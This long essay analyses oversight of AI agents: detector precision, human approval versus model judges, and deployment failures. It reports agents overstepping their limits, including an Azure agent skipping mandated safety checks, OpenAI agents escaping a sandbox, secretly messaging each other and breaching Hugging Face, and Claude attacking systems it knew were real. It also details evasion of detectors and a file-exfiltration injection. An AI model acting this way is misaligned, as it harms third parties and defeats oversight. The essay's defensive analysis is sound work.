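Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and ten of them are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it flags 9.5 hostile sessions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the sessions it flags are hostile.

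Let π be the share of sessions that are hostile, TPR the share of hostile sessions that the detector catches, and FPR the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The share of alerts that are true, called precision, is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Half the alerts are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal. Here, 0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.9999 × FPR, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless sessions. Catching more attacks hardly improves precision. At the original false positive rate, a detector that caught all ten attacks would still have a precision just under 1%.

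At five minutes per alert, the company's analysts would spend 84 hours a day reviewing alerts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, warns that false alarms do even more harm when they interrupt users. It predicts that users will stop trusting a detector within a day if it interrupts every software build.

The number of alerts matters as well as their precision. At the same 1% rate, a release agent with 20 sessions a day triggers only about six false alarms a month, all of which its maintainers can easily check. The base-rate objection is therefore much stronger for a central team that monitors thousands of agents than for a small project that monitors one.

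*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* shows the same effect with a real detector. The researchers trained it on tool counts and a few numbers about each session in AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. It reached an AUROC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions hostile, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With 0.1% hostile, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true. AUROC does not reflect this because it measures only how well a detector ranks sessions, regardless of how rare attacks are. In the eleven earlier evaluations the researchers audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of mixed test sets.

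A second check on the flagged sessions could reduce false alarms. If it kept 95% of the company's true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about ten false alarms and nine true ones would remain each day. This estimate assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but the harmless sessions that reach the second check are the ones that most resemble attacks. The AgentDrift detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks.

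A false positive rate of 0.01% is also hard to demonstrate. Another detector in the same study, which reads the full text of each session, flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. The true rate could still be 0.4%, which would mean 400 false alarms a day at the company. The company would need about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%.

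### Zavrak's test on unfamiliar tasks

Zavrak's study of agents' tool-call traffic shows how much a detector's score depends on how researchers divide their data. His main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It contains 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In 82% of the attacks, the attacker changed both what the agent sent to a tool and what the tool returned. In the rest, the attacker changed only one.

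Zavrak turned each session into a graph, with a node for every tool call and links between calls that followed one another or shared data. Each node held either metadata alone or numerical summaries of the call's content, with each summary computed from at most 512 characters.

He used 70% of the data for training, 10% to decide when to stop training and 20% for testing. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets. A task-disjoint split keeps all sessions of a task in the same set, so the detector is tested only on tasks that were not in its training data.

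| Detector | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Graph network, content | 0.992 | 0.891 |
| XGBoost, content | not reported | 0.975 |

Zavrak attributes the drop in the first row to memorisation. Different tasks use different tools, so under a random split a detector can learn which tools go with which task instead of what an attack looks like. Content features were less affected. The links between calls added little, since a simple network without them scored 0.896 on new tasks and the best graph network scored 0.917. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, outscored both networks without using the links.

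XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. At the company above, that would mean about 7,100 false alarms and nine true ones a day. A random forest, another tree method, had almost the same AUROC (0.974) but flagged 19.1% of harmless sessions. On a second dataset, ATBench, which has over 2,000 tools and mostly short sessions, the best AUROC was only 0.784.

Detection rates also varied widely by type of attack. In one test run, a graph network caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses but only 37% of the 57 that changed arguments alone. An attacker who wants the release agent to sign a different archive needs to change little more than a file path, which barely alters the text of the call.

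Even these scores may be too high, because the harmless sessions came from eight models and all the attacked ones came from a single model, glm-4-flash. A detector could therefore score well partly by recognising that model's style. Zavrak found that metadata alone could not identify glm-4-flash among the harmless sessions, but he couldn't rule out that the content features, which produced his best results, could identify it. Comparing harmless and attacked sessions from the same model would test this directly, but RAS-Eval has too few harmless glm-4-flash sessions.

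### New tools and accidental clues

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, detectors performed only slightly worse on new tasks, because all AgentDrift tasks in the same field share one set of tools. Performance dropped far more with new tools, simulated here by hiding tool names during testing. When a detector that reads the order of tool calls recognised none of the names, its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some names at random during training kept false alarms between 5% and 7%, but the AUROC still fell to 0.794.

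The researchers then tested detectors trained on AgentDrift on recorded AgentDojo runs, and none did better than chance. Both datasets contain accidental clues that a detector can learn instead of learning to recognise attacks. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appears in 74% of harmless sessions and fewer than 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless one, but a real attacker can use different words.

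AlignmentCheck is a published prompt for checking with a language model whether each action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It avoided this problem because it wasn't trained on either collection. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but its false alarm rate depended heavily on the model and the data. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless AgentDojo sessions and 31.3% of harmless AgentDrift sessions.

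### Attacks that look like normal work

*Detecting Shadow AI* describes an agent and an ordinary program that run the same script, with the same shell and pattern of network connections. Only the remote service differs, so a rule based on behaviour has to flag both or neither. The paper solves this by also checking which service the program contacts. That doesn't help with a hijacked agent, which may use its usual services, tools and credentials throughout.

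Anthropic's phishing exercise gave a classifier just as little to detect, because the malicious prompt came from the user. Anthropic also warns that after a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

Some attacks span more than one session. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a malicious document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual in either session. None of the benchmarks in the survey of 116 papers tests this kind of attack, so detectors' published scores don't measure how well they catch it.

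An attacker can also change the features that a detector measures. Many of the attacked AgentDrift sessions had short tool responses, and the detectors had learned this. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each injected response, the detector based on tool counts and session numbers caught only 3.3% of attacks, down from 77.1%. They didn't test whether the padded injections would still fool an agent, but an attacker could easily try adding harmless filler.

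### The time available

An agent can read a secret and send it out within seconds. The detectors in both studies classify only finished sessions, so they can't prevent this, however accurate they are.

The calculation needn't take long. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task, reports about one millisecond for a small classifier and four seconds for a model judge. Waiting four seconds before each of 50 calls would add more than three minutes to a session, but a harness could wait only before calls that are hard to reverse.

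A harder problem is that an unfinished session contains less evidence. When the release agent leaks a security report, it first reads a file that it often has good reason to read. The detector must then recognise the danger in the comment before the harness posts it, because posting it makes the report public. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating agent systems, lists as an open question which monitors can detect such drift early enough to contain it.

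Checking every action also gives a detector more chances to be wrong. Auto Mode, the model judge in Claude Code, blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If these errors were independent, it would wrongly block at least one command in about 18% of sessions with 50 harmless commands. It also misses about 17% of actions that go further than they should.

People respond even more slowly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's team considered speed the main difference from a human attacker, according to Willison (2026). An investigation that starts hours after an alert is too late to stop the first steps of such an attack, though it can still limit the damage.

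### When normal behaviour changes

A detector can become less accurate even when the attacks don't change. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports a detector that wrongly flagged 10.3% of clean sessions because the models looked up stored facts before drafting a message, which was harmless. These false alarms were concentrated in tests of two defences. When one of them, a prompt hardened against attack, was in use, the detector flagged 40 of 80 clean sessions. An operator who improves another safeguard may therefore have to recalibrate the detector.

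Raising the threshold until the number of alerts returns to normal may not restore the detector's ability to catch attacks. AgentDrift tested this with 200 unlabelled sessions from a new field. The detector that reads the order of calls then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks, which an operator who looked only at the number of alerts would not notice.

### What isolation hides

Companies often install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious processes and file changes. Claude Cowork confines the agent's code to a virtual machine, and Anthropic found that this also prevents EDR software from inspecting what happens inside, though the software can detect that the virtual machine is running. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, though Anthropic admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

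A company could put a second sensor inside the virtual machine, but code that gained full control there might switch it off. The company could also monitor tool calls and network requests as they cross the boundary, which is safer but reveals little about what a script does inside.

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a violation that such a log can miss. An agent editing a document runs a script, `audit.py`, which creates a forbidden folder, and a later step deletes the folder. The log shows only that the script ran, and the final files show no sign of the violation. The paper's evaluation system catches it by checking for the folder during the run, but someone has to specify that check beforehand.

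Removing the virtual machine so that EDR software could see the agent's activity again would usually lose more protection than it gained. The virtual machine keeps credentials away from the agent's code even without monitoring, whereas the EDR software would still have to recognise an attack and respond in time.

### What an unreliable alert is good for

Detection can still be useful despite these limits if the response to an alert is mild. An alert with a 1% chance of being right may justify holding a payment for two minutes, though not suspending an employee's account. At the company above, every true alert comes with about 105 false ones, so a hold is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping one attack outweighs the harm of 105 unnecessary delays.

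The response to an alert should also be easy to reverse, like a pause by OpenAI's monitor. An operator can interrupt people less by withdrawing only the risky tools. For example, the release agent could lose `post_comment` and `sign_release` for the rest of the session but still read code and run tests.

Operators can set a strict threshold for automatic intervention and a looser one for alerting a person. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a strict threshold caught only 11.3% of a coding agent's failed runs but raised no false alarms. A looser one caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alerts were correct. These were ordinary failures, and they seem to have been so common that even a random alert would usually have been correct, so a much smaller share of alerts would be correct for rare attacks.

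Detection can also help analysts decide what to read first. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the 10% of runs with the highest scores included 72% of the false claims of success, although half the flagged runs were harmless. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) recommends ranking alerts by severity as well, because analysts otherwise spend as much effort on minor anomalies as on critical failures. For the release agent, an unusual session that produced a signature should rank above one that only read files.

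Once analysts have confirmed an attack, they can often write a rule against it, such as an hourly cap on `list_inventory` calls. The harness can then stop the next attempt without a detector.

### What would settle the question

Zavrak's sessions and those from AgentDrift and AgentDojo all come from research benchmarks. A more convincing trial would run detectors alongside real agents at several companies for some months, with thresholds fixed beforehand. Analysts would investigate every alert and report the false alarms per 1,000 sessions.

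To find out how many attacks the detector misses, researchers would need a red team to plant harmless imitations of attacks in the live traffic, at times the analysts don't know. Reading a sample of the unflagged sessions wouldn't work, because the detector in the example above misses one hostile session per 200,000 sessions, and reviewers might read tens of thousands without finding any. The red team should adapt its attacks to the detector and spread some of them over several sessions. Planted attacks would far outnumber real ones, so the researchers would have to calculate precision for the real attack rate, or for a range of plausible rates if nobody knows it.

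The trial would also need tasks and tools that were absent from the detectors' training data, and at least one change of model. For every planted attack, the researchers would record when the agent made the first harmful call, when the alert arrived and when something stopped the agent. For a signature or a payment, the most important result is the share of attacks stopped before the first harmful call. If a detector stopped most of them with a false positive rate near 0.01%, operators of very large systems could reasonably let it block actions on its own. If its alerts usually came after the harmful call, it would still be useful for investigating attacks, but operators would need other controls to prevent them.

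## Who should decide when no rule settles the case?

The release agent's policy holds some requests for a decision, such as any request to sign `lib-2.4.1-windows.zip`. A behavioural detector can only flag the request as unusual. The operator can then ask a person or a model judge to decide, or refuse the request. If the operator refuses, the maintainers have to authorise a new task if they want the file signed.

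### Asking a person

A person may know things that no log contains. The maintainer might remember that the project dropped its Windows package last month, or call the colleague who supposedly asked for it. He is also accountable for the decision. These are good reasons to ask him about a release every few weeks, but weaker reasons for an agent to ask him a hundred questions a day.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve every file change, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, an effect known as approval fatigue. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can read files and write inside the project folder without asking, but has no network access by default. This cut prompts by 84%.

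Experienced users tend to watch the run instead of approving each step. In an Anthropic study cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber calls this a deliberate change of strategy, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses how small the rise in interruptions is. Interrupting can rescue a long code change that is going wrong, but a signature takes a single call, so an interruption comes too late to stop it.

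### What an approval rate can't show

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 70 and approves the other 93%. Someone who refuses 70 requests at random has the same approval rate but stops only about five of the harmful ones. If ten requests were harmful instead, the perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

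Users' other habits don't show who should decide either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they do read some of what they approve. But a user may reject a safe plan because it is badly designed.

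Researchers can measure carelessness only by planting requests whose right answer they know. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

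The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real maintainer. The comparison also covers only harmful commands, so a judge that refused every command would have scored 100%.

### What the reviewer sees

Some wrong approvals have little to do with fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

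*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better people decide with more information. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look fine.

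The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
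| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

Users don't always refuse an action after a good warning, either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of this overreach. In a second group, a model judge screened the actions first and referred all seven overreaching actions to the users, who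 still approved 46% of them.

Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Users who agreed may have wanted the call made. Only 21% let the agent announce publicly that they were travelling.

### Claude Code's auto mode

A model judge doesn't get tired and can give a decision before the agent's next step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how one makes its decisions.

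1. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. It then lets read-only tools and edits inside the project folder proceed without the judge.
2. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast first stage that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage objects, the model considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
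4. If the model still objects, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person.

The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Like the judge in Sambrook and Sovio's signing tests, it doesn't see the agent's explanations. It also doesn't see the tools' outputs, so if an agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, which the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

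Auto mode's first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. Auto mode therefore catches about 83% of such actions before they run, but with only 52 examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%.

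In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change), which didn't clearly permit it to overwrite the branch's history.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic concedes that it may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. But a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written their own rule allowing some shell commands. Auto mode ignores any such rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. It gives these users an imperfect check where they previously had almost none.

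Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and because users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

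In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Google's Beyond Zero

Google proposes a similar judge for every access to company data, whether by an employee or an agent. In *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), fixed policies set a minimum level of security, and a reasoning engine on top of them can allow an action, deny it or issue a challenge.

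The engine has to decide quickly, so most of the analysis is done in advance. Models turn staff records, project assignments and documents into attributes, such as a person's current work or a file's sensitivity. When somebody requests a file, the engine checks these attributes against policy, which is closer to applying a detailed rule than to weighing the whole case. A slower analysis can examine the wider pattern of activity and restrict access later.

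In Google's example, a salesperson's agent has permission to read sales reports but requests a highly confidential strategy document. Policy requires a relevant work assignment, and the salesperson has none. The engine first asks him to confirm that he wants access, then asks the team that owns the document. If he fails these challenges and the slower analysis finds a suspicious pattern, the system cuts off his access, usually without human review.

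Asking the document's owner is the most useful part of this design, for the same reason that Silverlock wants resource owners to support new permissions. For the release agent, the question would go to whoever is responsible for the signing key. But Valente and Zalewski don't report error rates or how often people face a challenge. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* describes itself as a foundational vision and promises implementation data in later papers.

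### Leaving less to judge

According to Silverlock, much current work tries to make each access decision smarter. Cloudflare's Agent Access Model instead denies any request outside the agent's task, so the agent can get that permission only through a newly authorised task.

Unlike a tired reviewer, a fixed refusal doesn't weaken when the agent keeps asking. Silverlock warns that an attacker can manipulate a judge's estimate of intent with the same text that steers the agent. The person who authorises a new task can also decide before the agent has read anything hostile. This approach can be combined with the others. Silverlock would reserve human approval for exceptional decisions, and suggests that a reasoning engine like Google's could judge the smaller set of actions that remains.

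The drawback is that work goes unfinished, and somebody still has to decide whether to authorise the new task. That person may approve it as carelessly as any other prompt. But people reject plans much more often than single commands, which may mean they examine a whole task more closely.

Yan's study is less encouraging. The third group of participants could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and the group blocked only 40% of all overreach. These were ordinary users, though, and a company's policy owners may be more willing to choose "allow" or "forbid".

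Refusal also has to cover every route to the same result. As *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal.

### A year of Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026), by the agent's engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describes their first year of running it in production. They agree that human review is right for irreversible, high-consequence actions, but argue that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time.

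The agent can currently read production data on its own, but a person must approve every change, and the platform blocks deletions. Changes to the runtime have mainly made it safe for the agent to investigate alone. Its code now runs in a small virtual machine without open network access, so it can install packages and start programs there without asking. When a tool needs to log in, a credential broker outside the machine supplies the secret for one call to one destination.

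These changes followed mistakes that approval hadn't prevented. In an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent found the login procedure in its own source code, rebuilt it and wrote a request asking a researcher to complete the login. The researcher did, and the agent saved the new tokens for reuse.

In another case, the agent had instructions to make five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which shuts it down and releases its hardware. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which deallocation had been safe and went ahead, using a route the approval policy didn't cover.

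Microsoft is now building a guard outside the agent that scores the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The agent could then restart a test machine that has provably stopped responding without waiting for a person, but the same command would need a person's approval if the target were critical or a check were missing. Mehta and Agarwal call this the least settled part of their design. They write that every change needs approval, but also that the guard already lets the agent take low-risk actions, so it is unclear how many changes the agent makes without approval today.

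Customers can choose how much autonomy the agent has. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* describes a read-only mode, a review mode in which a person approves each proposal, and an autonomous mode. According to the same document, an administrator can lend the agent temporary permission to run a command it otherwise couldn't. The result then names that administrator, and the command still fails if the administrator lacks the necessary rights.

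Mehta and Agarwal publish no counts of approvals, refusals or mistakes, so their account can't show how often people or the new guard decide correctly. It is still useful evidence of where an experienced operator set the boundary.

### A rebuild and a signature

Suppose leftover files make the release agent's tests fail. The agent asks to run `make clean && make`, which normally deletes the old build and compiles the code again. The current policy would block the command, but the operator could send such requests to a judge instead.

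A judge that reads only the command can't tell whether `make clean` will delete the build folder or the entire source code, because that depends on the project's Makefile. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Caper, which tries each command in isolation, as Tether does, and discards its changes if the command is rejected. A model judge decides, rather than a fixed policy, after reading a short report of what changed. Caper also holds back the command's output so the agent can't learn a secret before the judge has ruled.

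On a benchmark that hid harmful behaviour inside ordinary-looking tools, Caper let 7.8% of dangerous tasks end in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools. Each system attempted each task only once.

For a rebuild that the operator can undo, a judge is the sensible choice. Suppose 1,000 such requests include ten harmful ones. At auto mode's published error rates, a judge would miss about two of the ten and wrongly block about four harmless requests. If each miss took half an hour to repair, the repairs would take about an hour in total. A person who spent 33 seconds on each request would need more than nine hours, and at the best rate in Hossain and colleagues' study would still approve two or three of the harmful ones. These rates come from average requests, and unclear ones are probably harder,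 but the difference in time is large.

The rebuild can be undone only until the agent signs the result. If a wrongly approved command has planted malicious code in the package, restoring the workspace won't help anyone who has already installed it.

The agent's held request to sign the Windows archive should therefore be refused. A plausible file name was enough to fool the judge in Sambrook and Sovio's signing tests, and a person who sees only the same name has little more information. If the maintainers want a Windows package, they can review the code, register the hash of a clean build and authorise a new session to sign it. A person still makes the decision, but bases it on the code. This may delay the release by a day, which is acceptable for a project that publishes every few weeks.

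An urgent security fix is the hardest case, because users remain exposed while they wait for it. The maintainers can prepare by arranging who will review a release at short notice.

### Testing people and judges on the same requests

The choice between people and automated judges depends on their error rates, which nobody has yet measured properly. Anthropic tested people and judges on the same harmful commands but included no harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues gave people both harmful and harmless commands, but tested their automated monitor separately.

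Yan comes closest to a direct comparison, because the model and the participants considered the same 18 actions. The model flagged all seven cases of overreach and three of the 11 required actions. Participants who decided on every action let through about 40% of the overreach and refused about 6% of the required actions. The model was better at catching overreach but would have interrupted more legitimate work. The comparison covered only 18 actions and one model, which is too few to tell how widely the result applies.

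A better test would use matched requests, so that neither side could succeed just by treating certain commands as suspect. Caper's benchmark already pairs each dangerous tool with a harmless counterpart. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) varies the authorisation instead. It places each of 40 scenarios in four contexts, so the same operation may be permitted in one and forbidden in another.

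Developers would review these requests during long sessions on projects they know, and few of the requests would be harmful. The judge would rule on the same requests with the same information, and another group of developers would see the judge's opinion before deciding. Researchers would report how many harmful requests were approved, how many legitimate ones were refused and how long the reviews took, with separate results for reversible and irreversible actions. Some attackers should also choose file names and wording to suit the reviewer, since a judge that does well against careless attackers may still fail when attackers do this.

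To include the third option, the researchers would refuse the same requests in another set of runs and let people authorise new tasks. They would measure how much work was left unfinished and how many harmful requests people approved as new tasks. If people approved nearly as many harmful requests this way as they do in ordinary prompts, refusal would add delay but little protection.

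## How boundaries have failed in deployment

People and model judges can refuse only the requests that reach them. In the best-documented recent failures, the harmful action usually bypassed the check or passed one that examined the wrong detail. For each failure, an operator should ask whether the principle behind the boundary was wrong or whether somebody left a gap, misconfigured the boundary or had it check the wrong thing, because only a wrong principle is a reason to abandon the approach.

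### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Claude Code asks the user whether to trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of vulnerabilities in it, including three that relied on code running before the user had agreed.

In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change. The attacker has added a settings file, `.claude/settings.json`, which defines a hook. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up, so it ran the attacker's command before it asked the developer whether to trust the project, and answering no came too late to stop it. The attack didn't involve the model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it.

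Asking the user was sound in principle, but Claude Code asked too late. Similar fixes worked for all three flaws, and Claude Code now waits for the user to accept before it parses or runs configuration from the folder. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet, even if it seems local.

Order also matters in Cowork's file controls, which must resolve symbolic links (files that point to another location) before checking a path.

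Even with the fix, the hook can still run and do harm once the user accepts. The release agent's maintainers regularly open contributions from strangers and would be safer doing so in a container without credentials.

### Files that left through an approved domain

Cowork limits which internet addresses the agent's code can contact. One permitted address is `api.anthropic.com`, because the product can't work without Anthropic's own service. Someone outside the company reported that an attacker could use it to steal files:

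1. A malicious file gets into the folder that the user has shared with Cowork. It contains hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude follows the instructions and reads other files in the folder.
3. Claude sends those files to Anthropic's file-storage service with the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checks the destination, finds it on the list and forwards the request.
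5. Anthropic's server accepts the key and stores the files in the attacker's account.

Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine didn't help, because the attacker supplied a key instead of stealing one. The proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule checked only a request's destination, not whose account would receive the data.

Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and forwards only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine. The proxy also blocks headers that could make the server fetch content itself. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But code with full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy.

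Anthropic concludes that allowlisting a domain gives an agent access to every function reachable through it. The release agent's policy has this weakness, since it lets `fetch_url` download from any repository on `code.example.org`, including an attacker's. The operator should permit only the project's own paths and, for services that accept uploads, only the project's own account. These rules need more maintenance than a list of domains, because a service may move or rename its functions.

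### The July attack on Hugging Face

The largest failure of 2026 began in a test environment. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure the full ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model to exploit software flaws. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

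According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test containers were meant to have no direct internet access and to install software through an internal package service. But the service could reach the internet, and flaws in it gave the agents a way out. Many workloads also shared one credential that let them write to the service, and agents that were supposed to work separately used the service to leave messages for one another. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

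| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | On-call staff traced the scan to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, which they already controlled | Responders took it offline, then rebuilt it without the known weaknesses |
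| 8 July | Reached the internet again through a different flaw | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems, which set off another alert | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July, 12 days after the agents regained internet access and 55 days after they first had it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

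The response was therefore a greater weakness than detection. The alerts on 27 June and 5 July were correct, but responders let the tests continue after the first and resumed them two days after the second. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI closed the known routes but still assumed that a shared service could safely stand between the agents and the internet. The agents found another way out by the day after testing resumed.

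The difficulty of the tasks encouraged the agents to test the boundary. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An operator should expect the same persistence from any agent with an impossible job, such as a release agent that has to get an unpassable test to pass.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and around the wider cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services these machines share. Its monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20%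 to the computing cost of the model use it covers. OpenAI believes the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Since staff had already received a correct alert two weeks earlier, the rule on pausing may matter more than getting warnings sooner.

### Anthropic's test machines with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

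In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that everything was a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The boundary everyone relied on did not exist, so Claude could reach the internet without bypassing anything.

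The instruction probably made things worse, because Claude interpreted real systems as realistic simulations. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. The model had considered that the package registry might be real, but convinced itself that it wasn't. In four other runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. An unreleased model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it had already broken in.

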